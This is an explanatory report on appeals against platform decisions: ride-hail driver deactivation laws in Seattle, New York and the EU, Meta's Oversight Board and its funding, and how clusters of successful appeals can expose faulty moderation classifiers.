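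Companies have had to send Seattle records every quarter since July 2025, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. The office's *Reporting Guide for Network Companies* lists workers' preferred languages and home areas among the data to report, and explains how to count the length of a deactivation. These records could help the city find groups that lose access unusually often or for unusually long. This is a concern because the University of Washington study found racial bias in deactivations.

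### New York's driver panel and the figures about it

New York's first appeal system came from a 2016 deal between Uber and the Independent Drivers Guild, which is affiliated with the machinists' union but is not a union itself. Quartz's *Uber drivers fired in New York can now appeal* reports that drivers did not vote for the Guild and that it has no formal bargaining rights. Khafagy (2025) reports in *Uber-Backed Group Opposes Bill to Protect Drivers From Unfair Deactivations* that the Guild has received significant funding from Uber and that neither has disclosed the amount.

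Five drivers, chosen jointly by Uber and the Guild, sat on each panel. They could reverse a deactivation for cancelling or declining too many rides, but not one for low ratings or an alleged crime, according to Engadget's *Former Uber drivers can appeal bans in New York City* (2016). Other drivers are well placed to judge whether a cancellation was reasonable. But Uber reserved the final decision on which cases could go to the panel (Uber, 2020), so it could prevent the panel from hearing a case.

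The published results conflict sharply, and nearly everyone who supplied them has a stake in the outcome.

| Figure | Who compiled it | Their interest |
|---|---|---|
| Over 4,000 New York drivers reinstated in 2024, or 90% of cases opened | Independent Drivers Guild | It helps run the process, receives money from Uber and opposed a city law that might replace it |
| 95% of 154 drivers who appealed to Uber, and 98% of 86 who appealed to Lyft, still locked out | New York Taxi Workers Alliance, a rival drivers' group, and AALDEF, a civil rights organisation | Both supported the city law |
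| Fewer than 2% of Uber's New York drivers permanently deactivated in the first half of 2025 | Uber | It wanted changes to the city law |
| About 80% of the drivers whom Drivers Union helped in Seattle reactivated | University of Washington researchers | They were evaluating the scheme, not running it |

The Guild's claim implies about 4,400 cases in a year. Wishnia calculates that Uber's 2% would be about 1,500 drivers in six months if it applied to all of the city's roughly 80,000 active ride-hailing drivers. At that rate, the Guild would have reinstated more drivers in a year than Uber permanently deactivated. Many of its cases must therefore have involved old or temporary deactivations. An Uber spokesperson could not confirm the figure of 4,000 and said it might include deactivations more than a year old. The Guild's spokesperson said that drivers often lose access over late vehicle inspections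 or missing paperwork, and can return once they fix this.

The survey has the opposite weakness, because drivers who got their accounts back had less reason to answer it. The Guild suggested that its rival had been the victim of "some kind of fraud", but offered no evidence in its statement. Both results could be roughly right if the Guild mostly helps with paperwork and the survey mostly reached people accused of misconduct. A reinstatement rate is therefore of little use unless we know why each driver was deactivated. The Guild also says that every driver whose case went to arbitration returned to work (Khafagy, 2025, *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*), but it does not say how many there were.

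### New York's blocked law

In January 2026, New York's city council overrode a mayoral veto to pass Local Law 52, which would give drivers much stronger rights than the panel did. Uber and Lyft could deactivate a driver only for just cause, for a genuine economic reason, or where the law required it. Drivers could first try to resolve the dispute informally with the company, or ask DCWP to investigate. A driver who won would be entitled to reinstatement and back pay, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 276* (2024).

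The law requires 14 days' notice, but a company could act immediately over fraud, account sharing or alleged violence, sexual harassment or discrimination. Drivers accused of these things could contest the decision afterwards, which they cannot do in Washington State. DCWP's *Requirements for HVFHV Services and Protections for Drivers* (2026) proposes rules that would also make companies adopt progressive discipline, in which penalties increase with repeated misconduct, and send both an advance and a final notice.

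Judge Gregory Woods blocked the law with a preliminary injunction on 21 July 2026, a week before it was due to take effect. He found that the companies were likely to show that it severely impaired their contracts in order to benefit "a narrow class of drivers" (CNA's *Uber, Lyft win court block on NYC law*). The court has not finally decided the case, and unions and workers' groups have asked an appeals court to lift the injunction (Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*).

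In January 2026, New York's DCWP directed Uber to reinstate close to 10,000 delivery workers, according to *Major Victory for Delivery Workers* (2026) by NYC CLC, a federation of unions. That is five times the number of driver claims the city expected to handle in a year under Local Law 52.

### Safety, privacy and cost

Uber and Lyft argue that an appeal could return a dangerous driver to the road. Woods criticised the council for not considering passengers and pedestrians, who depend on companies to remove dangerous drivers quickly. According to Legal Newsline's *NYC blocked from looking over Uber’s, Lyft’s shoulders*, he also noted that Uber deactivates only 1% of its drivers a year and that the city had not shown how many of those decisions were wrongful.

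The first criticism is weaker against a law that allows immediate deactivation, but a driver could still win reinstatement because the company could not prove a true accusation. The second criticism is fair, and the city could answer it with an audit. Experts could recheck a random sample of about 385 deactivations to estimate the wrongful share to within five percentage points. They would have to report separately the cases where the evidence was inconclusive.

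A company can suspend a driver immediately to protect passengers, then provide back pay for the suspension if the evidence clears the driver. A fast hearing limits the amount owed. Companies could object that this makes them pay for acting cautiously on a passenger's complaint, but they are better able than one driver to bear the cost because they can spread it across millions of rides.

The burden of proof is harder to settle. Quartz (2026) reports that Uber called the city's procedure a "kangaroo court" because it would treat every deactivation as wrongful until the company proved otherwise. Requiring the company to prove its case makes sense when it holds the trip data and messages. But when the only evidence is one person's word against another's, whoever has the burden will usually lose. The decision-maker then also has to weigh the risk to future passengers, just as a platform weighs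 two kinds of error when it sets a deletion threshold.

Drivers need to know what they are accused of, but telling them can conflict with riders' privacy. Uber says that sharing riders' comments and complaints with drivers could expose the riders and help fraudsters avoid detection. Lyft objects to making alleged victims testify, because they might have to relive a traumatic event or see the driver stay on the platform. Since June 2025, Uber has notified drivers of complaints with a banner, which might show the date and that a rider reported being asked inappropriate personal questions. Drivers can respond through a form.

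This is a reasonable start, but it may be too vague for a driver to rebut, and a driver who made only two trips that day may be able to guess who complained. In serious cases, an independent decision-maker could read the full complaint, question the rider in private and give the driver a summary. A representative who had agreed to keep the rider's identity secret could check that the summary was fair. The driver still couldn't question the accuser directly, so the decision-maker should look for other evidence before making a deactivation permanent.

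The cost objection has the most precise figures. New York's budget office estimated that the city would need 170 staff, including 105 lawyers, and $23 million a year to handle 2,000 claims a year. That is $11,500 per claim and about 12 claims per employee. The law would also allow more than 12,000 drivers whom Uber had removed since July 2019 to request reinstatement. If all of them filed, the city would receive six years' worth of claims at once.

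### The EU Platform Work Directive

A directive adopted in 2024 regulates deactivations across the EU, which has an estimated 43 million platform workers. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) describes it as banning "firing by algorithm". Under Article 10, only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must also have enough trained staff with the authority to oversee and override their automated systems, and must evaluate the systems' effects on workers at least every two years.

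Under Article 11, the platform must give the worker written reasons no later than the day such a decision takes effect, and the worker can ask for a review. The platform then has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making its new decision or, if that is impossible, offer compensation.

This is stricter than the Digital Services Act, which requires human involvement only at the appeal stage and sets no fixed deadline. But the directive creates no new outside body, so a worker who loses the review depends on national courts and other existing procedures. A reviewer who approves every deactivation without examining it would also defeat the directive's purpose, much like Uber's symbolic reviews in the Amsterdam case.

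The directive's presumption of employment may help workers more than the review. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls their work, the directive presumes that they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise, according to The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Employees can usually rely on national dismissal law, which may offer an independent hearing.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), citing a count by EUobserver, lists Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia as the four that met it. Human Rights Watch had counted three in late November, leaving out Lithuania. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and a few had adopted parts of the rules. Eight, including Germany, had not published a draft.

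Workers normally cannot sue a private company under a directive until national law implements it. In most of the EU, deactivated couriers must therefore still rely on the GDPR's limits on automated decisions or on existing employment law. The European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to court and seek fines, but this will not restore workers' accounts soon.

### Sellers and the Platform-to-Business Regulation

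A seller whose shop is closed can lose as much as a driver who is cut off, but usually runs a business rather than working under the platform's direction. The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation, which has applied since July 2020, was written for this relationship. Under Article 4, a marketplace must give its reasons when it restricts or suspends a seller. It must also normally give 30 days' notice before ending its service to a seller entirely, though it can act sooner in some cases, such as repeated violations.

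Article 11 gives sellers a free internal complaint system and requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive, the main types and the average time to handle them. Small platforms are exempt. Under Article 12, larger platforms must name at least two mediators in their terms and pay a reasonable share of the cost. A mediator helps both sides reach a settlement but cannot order the marketplace to reopen a shop or pay for lost sales. The seller may have to pay part of the fee when their income has stopped, so mediation suits an established business better than someone selling from home.

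There is little evidence of how much sellers use the EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation. The complaint totals that marketplaces publish under the Digital Services Act do not show how many sellers lost a whole shop. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the Platform-to-Business Regulation as part of a package to simplify digital law, arguing that newer laws had largely overtaken it. If it is repealed, sellers would still have the Digital Services Act's internal appeals and non-binding dispute settlement.

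### Which decisions justify a hearing

| Review | Time | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| First internal review of a content appeal (invented platform) | 3 minutes of reading | $1.74 in wages |
| Appeals Centre Europe | 65 days on average | €95 fee |
| UK Financial Ombudsman Service | 46% of cases within three months | £1,174 |
| Drivers reinstated in Seattle | Median suspension of 111 days | Not published |
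| New York's planned driver investigations | Never started | $11,500, estimated |

New York's estimate is about seven times the Financial Ombudsman Service's cost per case, and over 6,000 times the wage cost of the invented platform's first review. Driver cases need more evidence than most complaints about banks, but the city also planned for an unusually large staff. If each employee had 120 productive hours a month, the planned staffing would amount to about 122 hours per claim.

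Suppose half of the claims have merit and a hearing reinstates 85% of the drivers who should win. At $11,500 a claim, each correct reinstatement costs about $27,000, or 31 weeks' full-time pay at New York's minimum for delivery workers. At the ombudsman's cost per claim, each would cost about $3,700, or four weeks' pay. These figures leave out the harm from reinstating a dangerous driver, which would raise the threshold for accusations of violence.

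A full hearing is therefore worth its cost when a full-time worker faces permanent removal over disputed facts, or when a marketplace closes a shop and withholds a large sum. A three-day suspension that costs a worker about $530 doesn't justify a hearing, but a second person inside the company can review it within a day. An expired licence needs neither a hearing nor a review, because the company can restore access as soon as the driver uploads a valid one. A written review or a panel of drivers can handle most cases of low ratings or frequent cancellations, with a hearing if the company wants to make the deactivation permanent.

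## Using a few rulings to correct many decisions

Many content decisions share a cause. When one entry in an image bank or one version of a classifier is wrong, thousands of appeals raise the same question, and a platform can settle them all with one ruling. The ruling can also help people who never appealed, provided that the platform applies it to earlier decisions and updates the software to match. A driver accused of misconduct still needs a separate hearing, because the facts of each ride differ.

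### From a cluster of appeals to a correction

Suppose the invented platform installs a new version of its nudity classifier. Each month this version removes 100,000 Spanish-language posts, and 30,000 of them are photographs of breastfeeding or surgery that the nudity rule allows.

The platform groups appeals by rule, language and the version of the model that made the decision. If it grouped them by rule alone, a fault in one language could be hidden among sound decisions in others.

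*Look for abnormal reversal rates.* At the platform's usual appeal rates, about 5,900 people a month appeal against the new version, and careful reviewers reverse 66% of its decisions, compared with 24% across the platform. If a group normally has an overturn rate of *m*, the typical chance variation among *n* decided appeals, called the standard error, is

√(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*)

For 100 appeals and a normal rate of 24%, that is about 4 percentage points. The group receives almost 200 appeals a day, so a rate of 66% would be unmistakable after reviewers had decided one day's appeals.

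A platform that monitors many groups needs a high threshold for flagging one. With 3,000 groups, investigating every one whose overturn rate is two standard errors above normal would produce about 70 false alarms each time. At four standard errors there would usually be none, but a group whose overturn rate had doubled to 48% would need about 50 decided appeals to cross the threshold. A language with three appeals a month would take well over a year to reach 50, so experts should look at any run of reversals in a small language even if it hasn't been flagged.

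Meta could have caught its mistake over the Colombian police cartoon early, because nearly all of the 215 appeals succeeded. If each appeal had a 24% chance of success, ten in a row would succeed less than once in a million times.

Specialists rule on test cases, some of them picked at random from the group so that the sample represents it. They add difficult posts, such as a surgical photograph in an advertisement, and some that the classifier was right to remove. If every test case favoured the user, the rulings would show that the classifier was wrong but not where the rule begins to apply. The specialists also record which facts decided each case, because engineers need those facts to find similar posts.

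*Reopen matching decisions.* If three months pass before the ruling, the classifier has wrongly removed 90,000 posts, and individual appeals have restored about 11,500 of them. Engineers retrain the classifier on the rulings and run it on every post still down. If it recognises 90% of the remaining wrongful removals and mislabels 3% of the correct removals as wrongful, it would propose restoring about 77,000 posts. Reviewers spend a minute on each post and are as accurate as the careful reviewers on ordinary appeals.

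| Invented platform | A month of individual appeals | Reopening after one ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that people read | 252,000 | 77,000 |
| Reviewing time | 12,600 hours | 1,280 hours |
| Wrongful actions reversed | 51,000 | 60,000 |
| Real violations restored | 9,600 | 300 |

Correcting one rule restores more posts than a month of appeals and takes about a tenth of the reviewing time, although the table doesn't include the specialists' and engineers' work. If the platform had acted after a week, the result would have been better still, because the classifier would have wrongly removed only 7,000 posts.

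A platform can use a ruling to fix the cause of wrong decisions. If the model caused the errors, engineers retrain it or raise its threshold. If reviewers misread the rule, they need better guidance. If the rule is bad, someone has to rewrite it.

The platform then measures again. The retrained classifier would make 3,000 wrongful removals a month instead of 30,000, but would leave up 2,100 more violations. Experts who rechecked 500 of its removals should find about 21 wrongful ones instead of 150. The group's overturn rate would also fall to about 25%, but the recheck is better evidence because deferential reviewers could cause the same drop in overturns.

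### Which decisions count as the same

Copies of one image are the easiest posts to match, but they can still need different decisions. Someone could, for example, post the Colombian cartoon with a caption threatening a particular officer. A platform can therefore restore copies automatically only where the image alone led to the removal. To find posts that share a fact pattern, such as photographs of surgery, a platform needs a classifier and usually a person to confirm the match.

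A broad definition helps more wronged users but also restores more posts that broke the rule. In the example, restoring every removed post without checking would reverse the 78,500 wrongful removals still in place, but it would also bring back almost 210,000 posts that broke the rule. That many violations might be acceptable for mild profanity but not for threats.

Reopening a decision also means undoing its consequences. If three of the ten strikes on a disabled account came from the faulty classifier, the platform has to recalculate the penalty as well as restore the posts. It must notify people who never appealed, since they have no reason to check. It can reopen only what it has kept, so the sooner it deletes removed posts, the less far back a correction can go.

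The Oversight Board says that when it took the cartoon case, Meta also restored other copies of the image. The Board then urged Meta to recheck banked images whose removal users often appealed successfully, and to limit how long a wrongly banked image stays in the bank after someone flags it. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta describes early tests of a "hygiene sweep", a tool that uses appeals to find the root causes of false positives. According to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's report on its first five years, Meta later introduced "spike" detection to spot a high volume of harmless posts matching a banked image. The report gives no count of corrected entries, so it is hard to tell how well this works.

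### How the Oversight Board chooses and decides

The Oversight Board is the main test of whether a few outside rulings can improve a large system. According to its *2024 Annual Report*, the Board received 558,235 appeals that year, a third more than in 2023, and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. Meta referred eight of the cases, and the rest came from users.

Users have no right to a ruling, because the Board chooses which cases it hears and looks for disputes that raise a wider problem. In 2024 its work on elections guided its choices, and it took cases on voter fraud, misinformation and political satire. Of the 65 decisions, 32 were standard rulings and 31 were summary decisions, which are short rulings on posts where Meta admitted its mistake after the Board asked about them. The other two were expedited decisions, which the Board issues within 30 days of accepting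 a case.

Standard decisions can take "the better part of a year", according to *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, an assessment by the technology newsletter Platformer. If the invented platform waited nine months for an outside ruling on its nudity classifier, the software would wrongly remove another 270,000 posts. Platforms should therefore find and fix faulty software themselves, and leave to outside bodies the questions that staff are badly placed to answer, such as whether a rule is fair.

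The Board's charter obliges Meta to obey its rulings on whether a particular post stays up. The Board's recommendations about rules and software can affect millions of posts, but Meta only has to respond to them publicly within 60 days and may refuse them. Paolo Carozza, one of the Board's co-chairs, told Platformer that it had always been "a little bit of a fiction" that individual rulings were very meaningful in themselves. He thinks a case matters when the Board connects it to a systemic problem, and that imitating a court has made the Board too hesitant to comment on anything outside its cases.

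The Board can use a policy advisory opinion to review a whole programme without waiting for someone to appeal. In November 2025, Meta asked for one on its plan to expand Community Notes beyond the United States. The feature lets users add context to misleading posts. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Board's March 2026 opinion set out when Meta should delay the launch in a country or leave the country out, for example under a repressive government or during an armed conflict. No appeal could have raised those objections in time, because the people at risk had not yet encountered the feature. But the Board can issue such an opinion only if Meta asks for one, and Meta does not have to follow the advice.

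### How much of the advice Meta follows

The Board had made 317 recommendations by August 2025, when it published its 2024 report. It says that 74% are "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does", which groups completed changes with unfinished ones and with work Meta says it was already doing.

| Status in August 2025 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 |
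| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta reports that it has done the work, or already did it, without published proof | 47 |
| Meta declined, in some cases after a feasibility study | 46 |
| Meta left the recommendation out of its response or reframed it | 26 |

Published information shows that Meta carried out 19% of the recommendations in full and another 15% in part. The first four rows of the Board's table add up to 243, which is 77% of 317 rather than the 74% the Board gives, and the whole table covers only 315. In its five-year report, the Board goes further and claims that Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. Some of the 89 in progress may well succeed, since software changes can take years, but they are not finished yet.

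Meta's record on the Board's recommendations is still much better than a count of verified changes suggests. Meta has turned down or sidestepped fewer than a quarter of them. The number with published proof of full or partial implementation rose by 32 from the previous report, and the Board checks Meta's claims by its own method.

Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). The appendix gives updates on 89 entries, some of which combine similar recommendations. Meta marks 21 of them complete, 49 in progress and 17 long term, and plans no further updates on the other two.

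Meta sometimes marks a recommendation "complete" when it has only partly followed it and has stopped working on it. The Board had asked for figures on account restrictions by region and country, with the reasons. Meta answered that its EU reports contain such figures and marked the recommendation complete, although those reports don't cover countries such as Brazil or India. The Board also wanted Meta to show that it gave most researchers access to a data tool within three weeks. Meta improved the application process but declined to share the list of researchers that the Board needed to check this, and closed the recommendation. An outside body therefore needs to define success before the platform responds, as the Board did here, and then judge for itself whether the platform has achieved it.

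### What the changes did for users

The Board and Meta have measured the effects of several recommendations. The figures in this table come from the Board's 2024 annual report and its five-year report.

| What Meta changed | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Allowed a slogan against Iran's Supreme Leader, literally "death to Khamenei", as political speech during protests | 29% more Instagram posts containing it from the same pages, groups and accounts |
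| Ended the near-automatic removal of "shaheed", an Arabic word loosely meaning martyr, beside the names of people Meta considers dangerous | 19.5% more daily posts using the word among those with over 50,000 views |
| Allowed some depictions of sexual harassment that raise awareness of it | Over 15,000 such posts identified in three months |
| Let people avoid a strike for a first, less serious violation by completing a short lesson | Nearly 3 million people started the lesson in three months, and at least 80% finished |

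Each change affected far more people than the ruling or opinion that prompted it, but the first two figures are weak evidence of how many. They compare the periods before and after a change, and people may post a protest slogan or the word "shaheed" more often because of events. The analysis of "shaheed" compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, when the news from the Middle East was changing fast. Comparing it with similar words whose treatment had not changed would have helped to separate the effect of the change from the effect of events.

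In three months, about 2.4 million people avoided a strike by completing the lesson. *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) gives the same completion rates and presents the result as a reduction in over-enforcement. But completing the lesson does not show whether the original decision was wrong. Meta's notice offers a choice between appealing and taking the lesson, and an innocent user may take the lesson because it is the surest way to avoid the strike. This helps the user, but Meta then gets no successful appeal that could reveal a faulty classifier. Meta could fix this by adding a button for people who take the lesson but still think the decision was wrong, and rechecking a sample of their posts.

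### Funding and the cost of a ruling

Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust and decides how much to add to it. Meta committed $130 million when the Board launched in 2020 and $150 million in 2022, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. Sources differ on the next commitment, in 2024. The Board's annual report describes a $30 million contribution that would fund it through 2027, while MediaPost and Quartz, both relying on Reuters, describe at least $30 million a year for three years.

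In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, from unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year, had signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying altogether after that. The sources also said that Meta was referring fewer cases and that staff expected layoffs. In May, Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta would provide enough new money to last through 2028, but didn't give the amount. MediaPost, citing Reuters, put it at $13 million. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* that Meta had transferred only part of the 2028 money by then.

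The Board's accounts would give the best estimate of what a ruling costs, but the published funding figures allow some rough ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Money received per ruling since the Board began | $280 million ÷ 200 rulings | $1.4 million |
| Annual funding per decision in 2024 | $30 million ÷ 65 decisions | $460,000 |
| The same number of decisions on a smaller budget | $13 million ÷ 65 decisions | $200,000 |
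| Annual funding per appeal received in 2024 | $30 million ÷ 558,235 appeals | $54 |
| Annual funding per strike avoided through the lesson | $30 million ÷ 9.6 million strikes | $3 |

Tolomia reports that the Board has received over $280 million and issued more than 200 rulings. The first result is too high if the trust still holds some of that money. The second and third results assume that the Board spends the amount Reuters says Meta promised for a year, and that the $13 million covers all of 2028. The last result assumes that people keep taking the lesson at the same rate all year.

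Cost per decision is a poor measure of the Board's value because a ruling that changes a rule is closer to policy research, which is not judged by the number of reports, than to a bank complaint. The Board spends far more per decision than the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which spends £1,174 on a case, but the comparison would be fair only if the Board's purpose were to give individual users a remedy. Dividing the budget by the number of avoided strikes overstates the Board's value. It gives the Board all the credit for a change that Meta designed, carried out and might have made anyway, and it includes strikes that users deserved among the benefits.

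A more useful measure would be the cost per wrongful decision that a ruling reversed or prevented. Meta would have to estimate this by rechecking random samples of decisions before and after each change. If the Board spent $30 million a year and its recommendations prevented three million wrongful removals, the cost would be $10 per removal prevented. With only 30,000 prevented, it would be $1,000, and Meta could do more for users by hiring reviewers.

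Funding also affects what the Board is willing to say. Kate Klonick, a law professor who chronicled the Board's creation, told Platformer that the arrangement "limits their willingness to push back". Members may not want to lose a well-paid position. The Board said little about several scandals at Meta in 2025, though it did publicly criticise the company that April for how it ended fact-checking in the United States. The 2026 negotiations show that the trust gives the Board little protection once it needs more money.

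### Can individual appeals fix a mass system?

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that a few rulings cannot correct many decisions. A platform's decisions come from thresholds, training data, staffing and written guidance, and reviewing results one at a time leaves these in place. Regulators who concentrate on appeals give users a procedure without changing the system that produced the error. In her view, regulators should examine how a platform designs and tests its moderation, and which mistakes it chooses to risk.

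Even flawless review of appeals would correct only 15% of the invented platform's errors. Careful reviewers correct four errors an hour when they handle ordinary appeals and about 47 an hour when they reopen decisions after the nudity ruling. Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights makes a similar point about the Oversight Board in Dawn's *Facebook board admits ‘frustrations’ in oversight work*, saying that effective oversight would have to be "a lot bigger and a lot faster", with power to make systemic changes.

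One reply is that a remedy for an individual is worth having even if it does nothing for the system. If a platform wrongly closes a shop, lowering its error rate later does not reopen that shop. Many mistakes, such as a reviewer misreading one joke, also have no wider cause to correct. A platform that worked only on faults affecting many cases would not help people whose cases are unusual.

Defenders of appeals can also answer that appeals reveal faults audits miss. Suppose a wrong entry in an image bank removes 2,000 harmless posts a month on the invented platform. A random audit of 5,200 of the platform's 10 million actions would probably include only one of those posts, so an auditor would have no reason to suspect a pattern. But at the usual appeal rate, 300 people would appeal over the same image. Appellants also know things an auditor cannot see, such as that they hold a licence for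 the music or that someone had taken over their account.

Neither reply refutes Douek's argument, because a platform could treat appeals as warnings of a faulty system without giving each one a lengthy hearing. The practical disagreement is about how to use skilled reviewers' time. It is better spent on finding the cause when a group of appeals has an abnormal reversal rate, and on the individual case when someone has lost an account or an income and no pattern explains it. Platforms in the EU can't do only the systemic work, because the Digital Services Act gives every user a right to an answer.

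The Board also lets outsiders comment publicly on its cases, which appeals and audits usually don't allow. It has received more than 11,000 comments. Klonick says that before the Board existed, civil society groups that wanted to influence a platform had to know someone at the company. She gives the Board a C but would still have created it.

### Rulings as evidence of systemic risk

The Digital Services Act links individual disputes to the design of a platform's systems. Under Article 34, very large platforms and search engines must assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks of their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Hughes (2026) points out in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that the measures it lists include carrying out the decisions of dispute settlement bodies. Hughes heads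 Appeals Centre Europe, so he has an interest in giving its rulings more weight.

A single ruling is weak evidence of systemic risk, but a group of rulings can show a pattern. The body sorts its rulings by platform, rule and language, and finds, for instance, that a platform repeatedly leaves up one kind of abuse in Polish. It reports the pattern to the platform and regulators. The platform then has to consider it in its next risk assessment, and if nothing changes, the European Commission can ask why. Each ruling remains non-binding, but a platform that has rejected hundreds of similar rulings will find it harder to claim that it did not know about the problem.

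Appeals Centre Europe has begun to use individual rulings to address wider failures, with more than 1,000 disputes from three campaign groups. According to Hughes, the rulings confirmed failures that the groups had already raised with platforms, often involving abuse aimed at the communities they represent. In April 2026 the centre sent the rulings as case studies to the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators and helps produce an annual report on systemic risks. Most of the posts were still online in June.

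Article 35 lets platforms choose among measures, so a platform can reject the rulings and argue that it reduces the same risk another way. Regulators could then ask for proof, such as a fall in missed violations of that kind in a random sample. They should also exclude default decisions, which do not show whether the platform's moderation was right.

### Learning only from those who complain

The regions that submit the most complaints may not be where a platform makes the most errors. Users in the United States and Canada submitted 33% of the Oversight Board's cases in 2024 and users in Europe 25%, while Central and South Asia accounted for 7% and sub-Saharan Africa for 3%. Those shares would be a poor guide to where Meta makes mistakes, because people may not know about the Board, may not trust it, or may find it hard to use in their language.

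The bias can be large even when reviewers are fair. Suppose two classifiers on the invented platform each wrongly remove 10,000 posts. Of the people affected, 15% appeal in one language and 3% in the other. Careful reviewers would reverse 1,275 removals in the first language and 255 in the second, making the first classifier look five times as bad. If the platform knows the appeal rate of wronged users, *w*, and the share of valid appeals that its reviewers grant, *s*, it can correct for this:

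wrongful actions = valid appeals granted/(*ws*)

The estimate is then 10,000 for both classifiers. The platform can estimate *w* and *s* from the random samples it rechecks to audit unappealed decisions. The correction fails where almost nobody appeals, because one appeal more or less would change the estimate enormously, so the random sample is the only usable evidence in those cases.

Without a correction, the bias toward people who appeal can grow. Engineers fix the faults that produce the most appeals, so the software improves more for people who complain than for those who don't. Organised groups can also attract more than their share of attention by filing many appeals. A platform can limit this by basing its decision to investigate on the reversal rate rather than the number of appeals, since many weak appeals would lower the rate.

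A body that chooses its own cases can favor places that send it few appeals. Carozza told Platformer that the Board is especially valuable in the global South, even though a third of its cases come from the United States and Canada. Deliberate selection can expose neglected problems, but it makes the rulings even less useful as a measure of how common each problem is. A body that wants to expose neglected problems and also measure how common they are could reserve a few places each year for posts drawn at random from regions and languages that send it almost no appeals.
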